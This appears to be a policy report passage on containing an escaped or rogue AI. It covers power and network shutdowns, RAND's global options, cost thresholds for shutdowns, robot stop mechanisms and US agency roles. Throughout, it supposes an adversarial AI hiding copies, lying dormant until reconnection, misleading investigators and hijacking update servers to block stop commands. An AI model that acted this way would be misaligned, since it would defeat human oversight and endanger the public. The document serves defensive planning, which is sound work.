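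Cutting the power is a weak backstop, partly because data centres have backup supplies. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on their own power. If officials cut power to a whole district, nearby homes could lose electricity while the AI system kept running. Officials would do better to have staff stop the model's processes or disconnect the building from outside networks, and to cut the power only if those steps failed. A model disconnected from outside networks may keep running, but it can do much less harm. Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

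### Why neutralisation comes before reconnection

If authorities reconnect the networks before neutralising the AI system, they may have to contain it again. By then the public will already have endured one shutdown and will be less willing to accept another.

Neutralisation may be easy after an accident. If several AI systems were coordinating in a harmful way, engineers might only have to remove the channel they were using. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting the affected machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis before they return to normal use. An adversarial system is much harder to neutralise, because it might have left copies elsewhere or might mislead the people examining it.

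The investigators' main problem is that a dormant system and a deleted one look the same. They can search the machines they know about, change every password and key the system might have obtained, and bring isolated sections back one at a time while watching for activity. Each day without activity makes them more confident, but a system waiting for full reconnection would also be inactive. The only sure methods Gruetzemacher identifies are to keep some containment in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and network equipment. He doubts that any government would do either unless the incident had come close to threatening human survival.

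Alex Sobel's proposed amendment in Britain includes a weaker version of this principle. Computer Weekly reported that a data centre would have to take mitigation measures and set up incident monitoring before resuming work. It would not have to show that the AI system was gone. This is a reasonable compromise for a Class 0 incident, since proof may be impossible to get and monitoring would catch many relapses. After a Class 1 shutdown, an independent body should check the search for the AI system before work resumes, because the companies losing money would otherwise decide whether reopening was safe.

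### Three global options of last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) considers which options might remain if a rogue AI had already spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He limits the paper to measures that could reach the whole globe and that the United States could conceivably take alone at short notice. Three options met these conditions.

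**AI tools.** Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power a rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need advanced hacking abilities, which Vermeer thinks would be available in a world where a rogue AI already had them.

The vermin would have to adapt fast enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally people could switch them off afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. The hunter/killer would have to stay under human control, and the limits needed for that might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. But it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power.

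Gruetzemacher, one of Vermeer's peer reviewers, would use such tools for neutralisation instead of containment, because they cannot immediately cut off the power and networks that a rogue AI depends on. This is sensible, because a hunter/killer released into isolated machines could do less damage if it went wrong, and officials would have more time to test it.

**An internet shutdown.** The aim would be to stop the rogue AI from spreading further and to prevent its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

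- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Washington would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could shut down its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be the most practical route. But other servers keep copies of the records, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. Losing the system might also trouble people more than a capable AI.
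- Workers could physically disconnect the exchange points where networks meet, and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

All three would badly disrupt finance, public safety, industrial control systems and military communications. At best, they would contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

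A nuclear weapon detonated high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. Vermeer doubts that the pulse would reliably destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly shielded.

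Another obstacle is the number of weapons needed. One detonation could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land (15 million square kilometres) would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

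Even a technically successful pulse could leave people worse off by destroying the power grids and communications they needed to fight any part of the AI that survived. It would also look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for a useful pulse could be met, especially worldwide. If officials knew where the rogue AI was, cutting power to that region would do less harm.

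He concludes that existing technical tools may be ineffective against a rogue AI that has spread globally. AI tools look more promising than the other two, but nobody has built them for this purpose. He therefore recommends more research, planning with other countries before a crisis, and above all prevention.

Vermeer considered only measures that one country could apply worldwide on its own, so he left out network segmentation and power cuts to particular data centres, which he thinks are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. His pessimism therefore applies to late, global measures and much less to early, local ones. He suggests combining his three options in layers, but they could interfere with one another. An internet shutdown would prevent a hunter/killer AI from reaching new machines, and an electromagnetic pulse could disable the data centres that AI ran on.

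### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how sure officials need to be before ordering a shutdown. Let C be the cost of the shutdown, L the loss if nobody acts, e the share of that loss that the shutdown would prevent, and p the probability that the threat is real.

If officials do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they order the shutdown, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The shutdown is worthwhile when

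C + p(1 − e)L < pL,

which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

Gruetzemacher suggests a rougher rule, that a class of measures is justified once the damage to society is of about the same order as the damage the measures would do. In the formula, setting L equal to C works only if officials are certain of the threat and the shutdown prevents all the loss. If the threat is 50% likely and the shutdown would prevent half the loss, L has to be more than four times C. Officials could also wait too long if they read his rule as referring to damage already done. A shutdown can't undo that damage, so they should compare C with the damage still to come.

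Cost figures for AI shutdowns are scarce, so the example below uses figures from other events. For a local shutdown, C is $129 million, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in May. This is a high estimate of what an owner would lose by closing one data centre for a day, though it excludes customers' losses.

The best available comparison for a national shutdown is a blackout. The blackout of August 2003 affected about 40 million Americans, some for up to four days. The US-Canadian task force that investigated it reported estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. Scaled up to the whole population and today's prices, that comes to roughly $60 billion to $150 billion, and the example uses $100 billion. A national shutdown would probably cost more, because in 2003 the rest of the country could send help.

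The first two values of L come from Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research. $1.4 billion is their threshold for bounded loss of control, and $30 billion is the loss in their least costly scenario. The $1 trillion figure and all the values of e are invented.

| Shutdown | Cost (C) | Share prevented (e) | Loss if nobody acts (L) | Worthwhile if the threat is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
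| One data centre, one day | $129 million | 80% | $1.4 billion | 11.5% |
| One data centre, one day | $129 million | 80% | $30 billion | 0.5% |
| National | $100 billion | 50% | $30 billion | Never worthwhile |
| National | $100 billion | 50% | $1 trillion | 20% |
| National, after the system has spread abroad | $100 billion | 5% | $1 trillion | Never worthwhile |

Officials can therefore close one data centre on fairly weak evidence. A national shutdown makes sense only if the threat is enormous and the shutdown would largely stop it. In the case shown in the last row, leaders might feel the greatest pressure to do something drastic, but the shutdown would cost $100 billion and prevent at most $50 billion of losses.

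A false alarm costs C and prevents nothing. If officials closed a data centre every time the chance of a $1.4 billion loss reached 11.5%, they would act on nearly eight false alarms for each real threat, and those false alarms would together cost about $1 billion. If they ordered national shutdowns at the 20% threshold, four out of five would be mistakes, and those four would cost $400 billion in total. The calculation leaves out deaths among people who depend on electrical medical equipment, and the loss of trust that would make the next order harder to enforce. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that an AI shutdown power could cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

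The cost also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. If investigators need five days to search the data centre for copies, C rises to $645 million and the threshold in the first row rises from 11.5% to 58%. A ten-minute interruption would cost about $900,000 in revenue, so if it prevented as much of the loss, it would be worthwhile at a probability of less than 0.1%. This difference is the best argument for making circuit breakers automatic and keeping human judgement for longer shutdowns.

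The formula works poorly for extreme losses. The highest loss in Apollo's scenarios is $550 trillion, and even a 0.04% chance of losing that much would justify the national shutdown if it prevented half the loss. Nobody can estimate a probability that small for an event that has never happened. For threats of this size, officials should first ask whether the shutdown would work, since engineers can partly test that in advance.

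### Whether a capable system would survive anyway

Many critics think a shutdown would fail against the systems that most need stopping. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because AI systems run across many data centres worldwide that have backup systems. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is also on phones and laptops, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

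In the formula, the critics are arguing that e is close to zero. That would rule out an expensive national shutdown, but not necessarily a cheap local one. Even if closing one data centre prevented only 10% of a $30 billion loss, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real threat were above 4.3%. The objection is also much weaker before the system has spread, which is a reason to act early.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater give a more ambitious reply in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They argue that even an AI system far more intelligent than any human would be subject to the limits of physics, mathematics and computation, so engineers could build defences on those limits without outthinking the system. For example, if two people encrypt a message with a truly random key that is as long as the message, use the key only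 once and keep it secret, no amount of intelligence will reveal the message.

An AI system could still try to persuade one of the two people to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion might fail or expose the attempt, and that organisations can require several people to approve any important action. They aim to give people time to respond, rather than perfect protection, by making each attack slower, more difficult and easier to detect.

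Gruetzemacher applies the same idea to infrastructure. Power stations, for example, could keep a physical shutdown control that no one can override through a network, and require two people to be present for a restart. Robots could stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment under human control. Measures like these would raise e, because officials could reach more of what the AI system depends on.

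Stocks of food and medicine, and spare capacity in the power grid, would lower C. If such preparations halved the cost of the national shutdown in the example to $50 billion, the threshold for a $1 trillion threat would fall from 20% to 10%. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders who know the public can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one when they need to. He also thinks this could deter an AI system from trying to take control. That claim is much more speculative, because it assumes the system weighs its chances as a cautious human opponent would.

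The blog post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences strong enough to stop a rogue superintelligent AI from doing harm would also work against one directed by a criminal or a hostile state. They would make openly available models less dangerous too, which a shutdown order to the developer cannot do.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater's defence, though, is still an untested hypothesis. Hospitals and power companies are also much harder to protect than secret messages, because they have old equipment, many suppliers and staff who need remote access. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition that must hold for people to regain control, and then to secure each one. He expects this to need large resources and continual updating, and is unsure which organisation could manage it.

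## National robotics programmes and the shutdown of machines

Closing a data centre may not stop the machines that were taking instructions from it. A delivery robot with its own computer may continue its last task, and a driverless car that loses its connection still has to deal with the traffic around it. Such machines are cyber-physical systems, meaning that software controls physical equipment, which can block a road or injure someone. Many governments are funding their wider use in factories, on streets and in armed forces.

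Gruetzemacher counts robots among five kinds of infrastructure that an escaped AI system would need to operate worldwide, along with data centres, networks, factories and power supplies. Today such a system would rely on people to replace failed chips and keep the electricity on, but with enough capable robots it would need people less. He also roughly ranks shutting down robots as causing more collateral damage than shutting down networks. That is hard to believe given the number of robots in use today, because most hospitals and banks could manage a day without robots much more easily than a day without networks.

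### What the programmes aim for

China has the largest national robotics programme. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reports in *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) that China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes robotics central to the country's industrial system and steers AI research towards physical uses. Takayuki Ito, then IFR's president, said in *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of New Five-Year Plan* that thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow the national one. Funding comes from many sources, including a state-backed fund, announced in March 2025, that is meant to raise about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics, AI and other advanced technology.

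The plan also calls for technological self-reliance. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the industrial robots installed in the country in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), and foreign companies supplied the rest. A Chinese official who wanted to stop every robot in a province would therefore need help from both.

The United States has no comparable plan. Some American robot makers were still asking for more government support when the Commerce Department invited them to a meeting in March 2026, and the head of one, Apptronik, had called for a national strategy the year before, according to Semafor's *US government to meet with robot-makers as China competition intensifies*. The armed forces are an exception, with a programme of about $1 billion to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones.

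The US government has done more to keep foreign robots out. Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July the agency stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged machines, unless the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) approves them. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a finding by security agencies that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots".

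Under the ban, owners can keep the robots they have, shops can keep selling models that the agency has already authorised, and federal agencies can buy any robots they choose, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. The ban would also have blocked security updates to robots already on the market, so the FCC (2026) had to waive that part of it. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The waiver is sensible because unpatched robots are easier to hack, but it also lets foreign manufacturers keep sending software to robots in American buildings, and a hijacker could use the same route.

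On 28 October President Trump accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he ordered trade talks instead of tariffs. The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) reports that the department also found that equipment from some foreign entities poses cyber risks because factories and defence systems depend on it. American companies could not quickly replace this equipment. The proclamation, quoted in Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026), states that the country "lacks the capacity" to meet its needs domestically. The chipmaker Intel has already needed a one-year FCC waiver to keep using and servicing certain automated vehicles in its American plants.

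South Korea wants a million robots in use by 2030, and expects government and industry to invest more than 3 trillion won (over $2 billion) by then. Japan's Moonshot research programme aims to develop robots that learn and act on their own alongside people by 2050. The European Union mostly pays for robotics through Horizon Europe, its general research fund. In all three, the rules on stopping a machine are in product or traffic law, separate from the programmes that pay for robots.

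| | Main aim | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | A relevant safety or security rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI-powered robots across industry by 2030 | 354,000 | Carmakers must file remote software updates with regulators before sending them |
| United States | More domestic production, fewer foreign machines | 38,400 | No new foreign-made mobile robots without approval |
| Japan | Autonomous robots that learn, by 2050 | 36,200 | Remotely operated delivery robots must have a stop button on the body |
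| South Korea | One million robots in use by 2030 | 30,200 | Robots that use pavements need a safety certificate |
| European Union | Research and industrial competitiveness | About 60,000 | From January 2027, a supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machinery remotely |

The figures for the United States, Japan and South Korea come from ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). The European figure is an estimate based on Germany's 24,800 installations, which were 41% of the EU total. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reported that EU installations fell by 11% in 2025, while China's rose by 20%.

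### How many machines there are

Factories around the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most are arms fixed to the floor. The IFR reported in September that companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Service robots are more relevant to emergency planners because many of them move among people.

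Humanoids and driverless cars are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled just over 3,000 vehicles for a software fault in December 2025, which roughly indicates the size of its fleet at the time. The Chinese operators Baidu and Pony.ai each had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of that year. All these fleets have probably grown since.

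The number of companies that can send software to the machines matters as much as the number of machines. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States over weaknesses in its driver-assistance system, and fixed most of them by sending new software wirelessly. An AI system that took over such a company's update servers could reach the cars without breaking into each one. One well-connected fleet could therefore be a greater danger than five million robots from hundreds of manufacturers, many without an internet connection.

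### RAND's case for acting early

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main argument for treating robots as a national security problem. RAND issued it as a working paper in April 2025, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025). The final version followed in September.

The argument rests on the spread of robots and the possibility that AI will become able to do any intellectual task a human can, which the paper calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). If a robot can move freely, handle objects and run such a model on its own computer, an attacker who gains control of it can do nearly anything a person in the same place could. Vermeer and colleagues compare this to an insider threat, such as a disloyal employee with a key to the building. Millions of robots could be "a software update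 away" from serving an enemy. The attacker might be a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system that has escaped control.

One worst-case scenario is set at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the motorways to keep out the fire brigade and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the two ports handle a third of US container shipping. Repairs could be slow, because robots may by then have replaced many of the workers who know how to do them.

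Vermeer and colleagues recommend three layers of protection: safe design, then physical and digital security, then law. The most useful design principle is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need hands, and a machine without a powerful computer on board is less useful to an AI system looking for a body. Regulators would ask a manufacturer to justify each added ability. The paper also suggests some specific rules:

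- A robot could receive software updates only when parked and plugged in at an authorised charging station.
- It could accept wireless signals only from authorised controllers, over an encrypted link.
- It would carry a receiver that makes it keep away from sensitive sites, and another that makes it shut down safely.
- It would broadcast its location and condition to people and machines nearby.
- Civilian robots could not combine weapons with general abilities and AGI.

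These are examples for discussion, and no American law requires all of them. The rules for drones come closest. Since 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration has enforced a rule that most registered drones must broadcast their identity and position. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market, used to build in keep-away systems that stopped its drones from entering restricted airspace. In January 2025 it replaced most of these limits in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI had added the limits by choice, and other companies can remove voluntary safety features in the same way.

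Vermeer and colleagues admit that almost every restriction has an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They find that a government could adopt few, if any, comprehensive limits on robots' abilities and be sure not to regret them. They still want an agency to start work now, while designs and standards are cheap to change. This argument is strong, because building a stop receiver into a new robot costs little, while fitting receivers to a million old robots would cost a great deal. The paper's statistics are much weaker support, because they compare the number of robots and AI users worldwide with the number of American soldiers and federal employees, which implies that each official would have to restrain several machines in person.

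### Whether robots are too few or too limited to matter

A sceptic can reply that the dangerous combination hardly exists yet. Stanford's review of emerging technologies (2026) notes that autonomous robots do best in structured, predictable settings and that people still have the advantage elsewhere. Its robotics chapter explains that a robot's parts, their integration in one body, and the software that links perception to action must all work together. A language model can learn from an enormous stock of existing text, but there is no comparable record of physical tasks such as opening doors. The 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025 would also be of little use as an army, particularly because they need charging every few hours and people to repair them.

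This is a good answer to the fear that robots could soon replace the people an AI system depends on, but it is less reassuring about disruption, because a car can block an ambulance without being able to handle objects. A few hundred robotaxis stopped at the right junctions could halt traffic in a city centre, and several cities already have that many. Military drones are another exception, since armed forces buy them in large numbers and they are designed to do damage.

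Researchers have done little work on how to stop a robot that an AI system controls. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists how monitoring and shutdown work with robots among the open questions.

### A stop order on its way to the machine

Suppose officials learn that delivery robots of one make are following instructions that nobody at the company sent. To stop the robots, the officials have to find out which ones are affected, order someone to act, get a command to each machine and check that it has stopped.

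Governments trying to shut down robots may fail at the start because they do not know where the robots are. Cars have number plates, and American drone owners have to register all but the lightest recreational models. No similar national register covers robots that walk or roll. The FCC authorises models, so it could tell officials which are legally on sale but not who owns each machine. China is better prepared for electric cars, which send their location and condition to monitoring centres that the government can use. This data would also help the police follow an ordinary driver, which is a serious argument against copying the system for every household robot.

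Officials also need someone to give the order to. With robotaxis this is easy, because one company runs the fleet and needs a permit. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, with immediate effect. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The regulator said that Cruise had at first shown it only part of the video of the collision. The order applied only in California, and Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers in other states until the company itself stopped them two days later.

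Delivery robots are harder to shut down if their manufacturer is abroad. American officials can give orders to the importer or to the shops and restaurants that use the robots, but these may be unable to stop a whole fleet. If the manufacturer's government considers the order a pretext for a trade war, the company may not be free to help. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise doubted that a wide shutdown was feasible and saw that they would need foreign companies' cooperation. The FCC ban will slowly reduce this dependence, but it does not affect robots already in use.

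Even a willing manufacturer may be unable to send the command safely. If an AI system controls the company's update server, it can block the stop command or replace it with one of its own. Attackers may also be able to take over robots without going through the manufacturer. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker could use one infected robot to infect others within range.

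The best precedent for a compromised channel is from 2015, when two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB sticks with the corrected software, which was secure but slow. Meanwhile, the mobile network Sprint blocked the kind of traffic the researchers had used, which protected the cars without requiring any change to them. Mobile operators could similarly block malicious traffic to compromised robots that depend on their networks.

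### When stopping is dangerous

A machine can still cause harm after it has stopped. After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, it stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about six metres. The manoeuvre was a safety feature meant to get a car out of traffic after a collision.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow, and cars waited in the middle of junctions until Waymo suspended the service. An order to stop every robotaxi in a city during an emergency would similarly block roads when ambulances most needed them.

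Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight. A ground stop like the one in November halts only departures. On 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration went further and ordered every civil aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest suitable airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed, most within a few hours. But each had a pilot who could understand an unusual order and choose a safe way to carry it out.

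Vermeer and colleagues want to build some of that judgement into machines. A robot that receives a shutdown signal would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then move to a safe place to wait for repair. A drone with nowhere to land would crash where it could do the least harm. This works for a faulty robot whose navigation is intact. If a hostile AI system controls the navigation, it would be better to cut the motors at once, because letting the robot travel gives that system more time.

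Officials also have to check that the machines stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sends a stop command to 100,000 robots and 98% respond. If 50 teams can each switch off two robots an hour, the remaining 2,000 will take 20 hours. It will take much longer if nobody knows where those robots are.

### Remote stop, physical switch or loss of charging

| Method | Who has to act | How fast it works | What can defeat it |
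|---|---|---|---|
| Remote stop | Manufacturer or fleet operator | Seconds or minutes for every machine with a signal | Compromised software, no signal, or an uncooperative company |
| Physical switch | Someone beside the machine | At once, but one machine at a time | A machine that keeps moving, or is too dangerous to approach |
| Loss of charging | Owners of chargers, or the grid operator | About half an hour for a small drone, hours for a humanoid, a day or more for a car in light use | Spare batteries, chargers elsewhere, or a petrol engine |

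A remote stop is the only one of these methods that can halt a large fleet quickly, but it is also the only one that a hacker could use against the public from another country. If a single code could stop every robot in a country, whoever stole it could halt hospital deliveries and ground fire-fighting drones. Separate codes for each manufacturer would limit the damage, though officials would have to contact each manufacturer. The encrypted link that Vermeer and colleagues propose, which only authorised people could use, would make theft harder but would not remove the risk.

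Physical switches suit factories best, because industrial robots normally have a red emergency button within reach and staff know where it is. In the street, a button on each robot lets a passer-by stop one that is about to hurt someone, but it also lets anyone stop a delivery without good reason. The switch should cut power to the motors directly, because a stop command sent through the robot's computer can fail if that computer is compromised. A walking robot may fall over when it loses power, so the person pressing the button needs to stand clear.

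Cutting off charging works even if the manufacturer has lost control of its software, but it is slow, and a robot may run out of power in a doorway or on a railway crossing. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a humanoid that changes its own batteries, so some robots could keep running through a power cut if charged batteries were available. Switching off the chargers is much better than switching off the local grid, which would also turn off traffic lights.

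Updating robots only at wired charging stations, as Vermeer and colleagues suggest, would keep out an attacker using a radio but not one who controlled the manufacturer, because the station would deliver the malicious update as if it were genuine. It would also slow down an urgent repair. Tesla could begin sending its fix to millions of cars within days of the recall, wherever they were parked. For robots that return to a charger every few hours, the delay is short enough to accept.

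These methods work best together. Officials could send a remote stop first, then switch off chargers for any model that did not respond, and send people with the right tools to the machines that were still moving.

### Whether a government can order a stop

No national robotics programme is known to require machines to have an emergency stop that a government can order. Such a rule could still exist in one of China's thousands of regional and sectoral plans, or in a technical annexe elsewhere. The FCC's notice and fact sheet on foreign robots mention no such requirement.

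The closest existing provisions are in ordinary traffic and product law. Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send robotaxi companies an electronic message that marks out an area, and a company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This lets officials reach the companies quickly and doesn't leave the cars standing in the road. But the law covers only driverless vehicles in one state, and the measure works only if the company still controls them. The EU's new machinery rules will require a remote stop for autonomous mobile machinery, but the supervisor who uses it will work for the owner. To stop a whole fleet, officials would have to order its owners to act or have the product withdrawn from the market.

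The United States could require shutdown controls on some robots without waiting for Congress to pass a robotics law. The Department of War has been granting exemptions from the FCC ban in batches since September, and Mintz reports that it considers security risk, supply chains and a company's commitment to manufacturing in America. The department could also ask each applicant to show that a robot has a hardware stop and that someone in the United States can stop the whole fleet at any hour. This would cover only new foreign models, but their manufacturers have a strong reason to agree, because they cannot sell those models without an exemption.

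## Coordinating agencies and companies

The United States already relies on three federal bodies to keep out foreign robots: the FCC, the Department of War and the Commerce Department. An AI system that spread from a data centre into hospitals and delivery robots would involve many more, along with several companies and every state where the machines were running. Some of these bodies have legal powers, some understand the model and some have staff near the equipment, but none has all three.

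### Who would do what in the United States

A response involves at least six jobs: assessing the model, finding the cause, ordering a shutdown, enforcing the order, protecting essential services and informing the public.

The government's specialists in assessing models work at a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because President Trump told the executive branch on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The NSA also has an AI security centre.

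The FBI investigates attacks. Its parent, the Justice Department, announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate cases involving AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as countering misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. A system that escaped control without anyone misusing it would not fit that purpose well, though the FBI could still investigate the system's break-ins. The task force can ask prosecutors to notify it before they open a case, and Bracewell expects this to slow prosecutors down.

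CISA, Homeland Security's cyber agency, helps victims and warns others. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect their systems, but for the most part it can only advise the private companies that own power stations and hospitals.

States have their own police, emergency offices and National Guard units. On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If these recommendations become law, California could order a developer to switch off a model that the FBI wanted to keep running and monitor so that investigators could trace its copies.

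| Job | Bodies that hold or claim it | Gap or duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | CAISSI, the NSA, auditors whom the companies hire | Duplicate, and none has a clear right to enter an unwilling developer's systems |
| Find the cause | FBI, Justice Department task force, intelligence agencies | Duplicate, while the developer holds much of the evidence |
| Order a shutdown | Commerce through export controls, the president through older emergency laws | Gap: no clear power over a model running inside the country |
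| Enforce the order | Justice Department through the courts, Commerce for export orders | Gap, until someone can issue a valid order |
| Protect essential services | CISA, regulators such as the FAA, the Pentagon for its own networks, states | Duplicate, but workable if each knows its own sector |
| Inform the public | White House, Homeland Security, regulators, governors | Duplicate: no agreed spokesperson |

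Congress could fill the gap over orders by passing the AI Kill Switch Act. Resolving the duplication would take less legislation but more discipline, because each agency has some reason to keep its part.

The type of incident is a poor basis for choosing a lead agency, because officials would have to know the cause before they knew who was in charge of finding it. A new federal definition could still lead agencies to divide the work that way. On 16 October, CAISSI's parent institute, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. The practices define an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. If an attacker planted the instructions, the actions count as instructed, and the event is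 mainly an ordinary cyberattack. This distinction is useful for a report written after the incident.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the national intelligence director, chairs it, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times reported that Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and that David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

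None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, which forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June, or from Homeland Security, which includes CISA. The force can consult both departments, but in a crisis its leaders would have to ask other officials to use the departments' powers and staff.

The force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The charter's reported subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do. The force also plans to examine risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, water and the emergency services.

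The meeting that day produced three practical decisions. The president's science advisers were asked to write a report, which will cover "model control and accountability" as well as cyber and biological risks. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the companies' safety promises. Michael was to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

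Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, suggests that the reporting system may matter more than the visa applications that preceded it. The system could do so if developers use it. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said on 17 October that the force was considering whether to make reporting mandatory. The force can recommend a requirement, but a lasting one would probably need an act of Congress.

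The new system could also add to the confusion. Under a 2022 law, reports of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure go to CISA. A developer whose agent broke into a California hospital might have to consider notifying the Pentagon, CISA, the FBI and the state's emergency office, while the hospital made its own calls. A single form that a duty officer forwarded to all these agencies would save time, but more people would see the company's secrets, and one officer's mistake could leave every agency uninformed.

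Critics, including Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, object that the force has no authority from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with congressional backing, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. The objection about authority is right for orders to companies, since a task force cannot acquire powers that its members' agencies lack. It is weaker for coordination, because a president can already tell his own departments to share information and follow one lead, and can do so quickly.

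It is unclear whether the force would direct a response. Its remit includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, but no such plan was public in early December. During the November outages, Clayton, the FBI and the secretaries of transportation and homeland security all explained events to the public, as they might have done without the force.

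### The White House Accord

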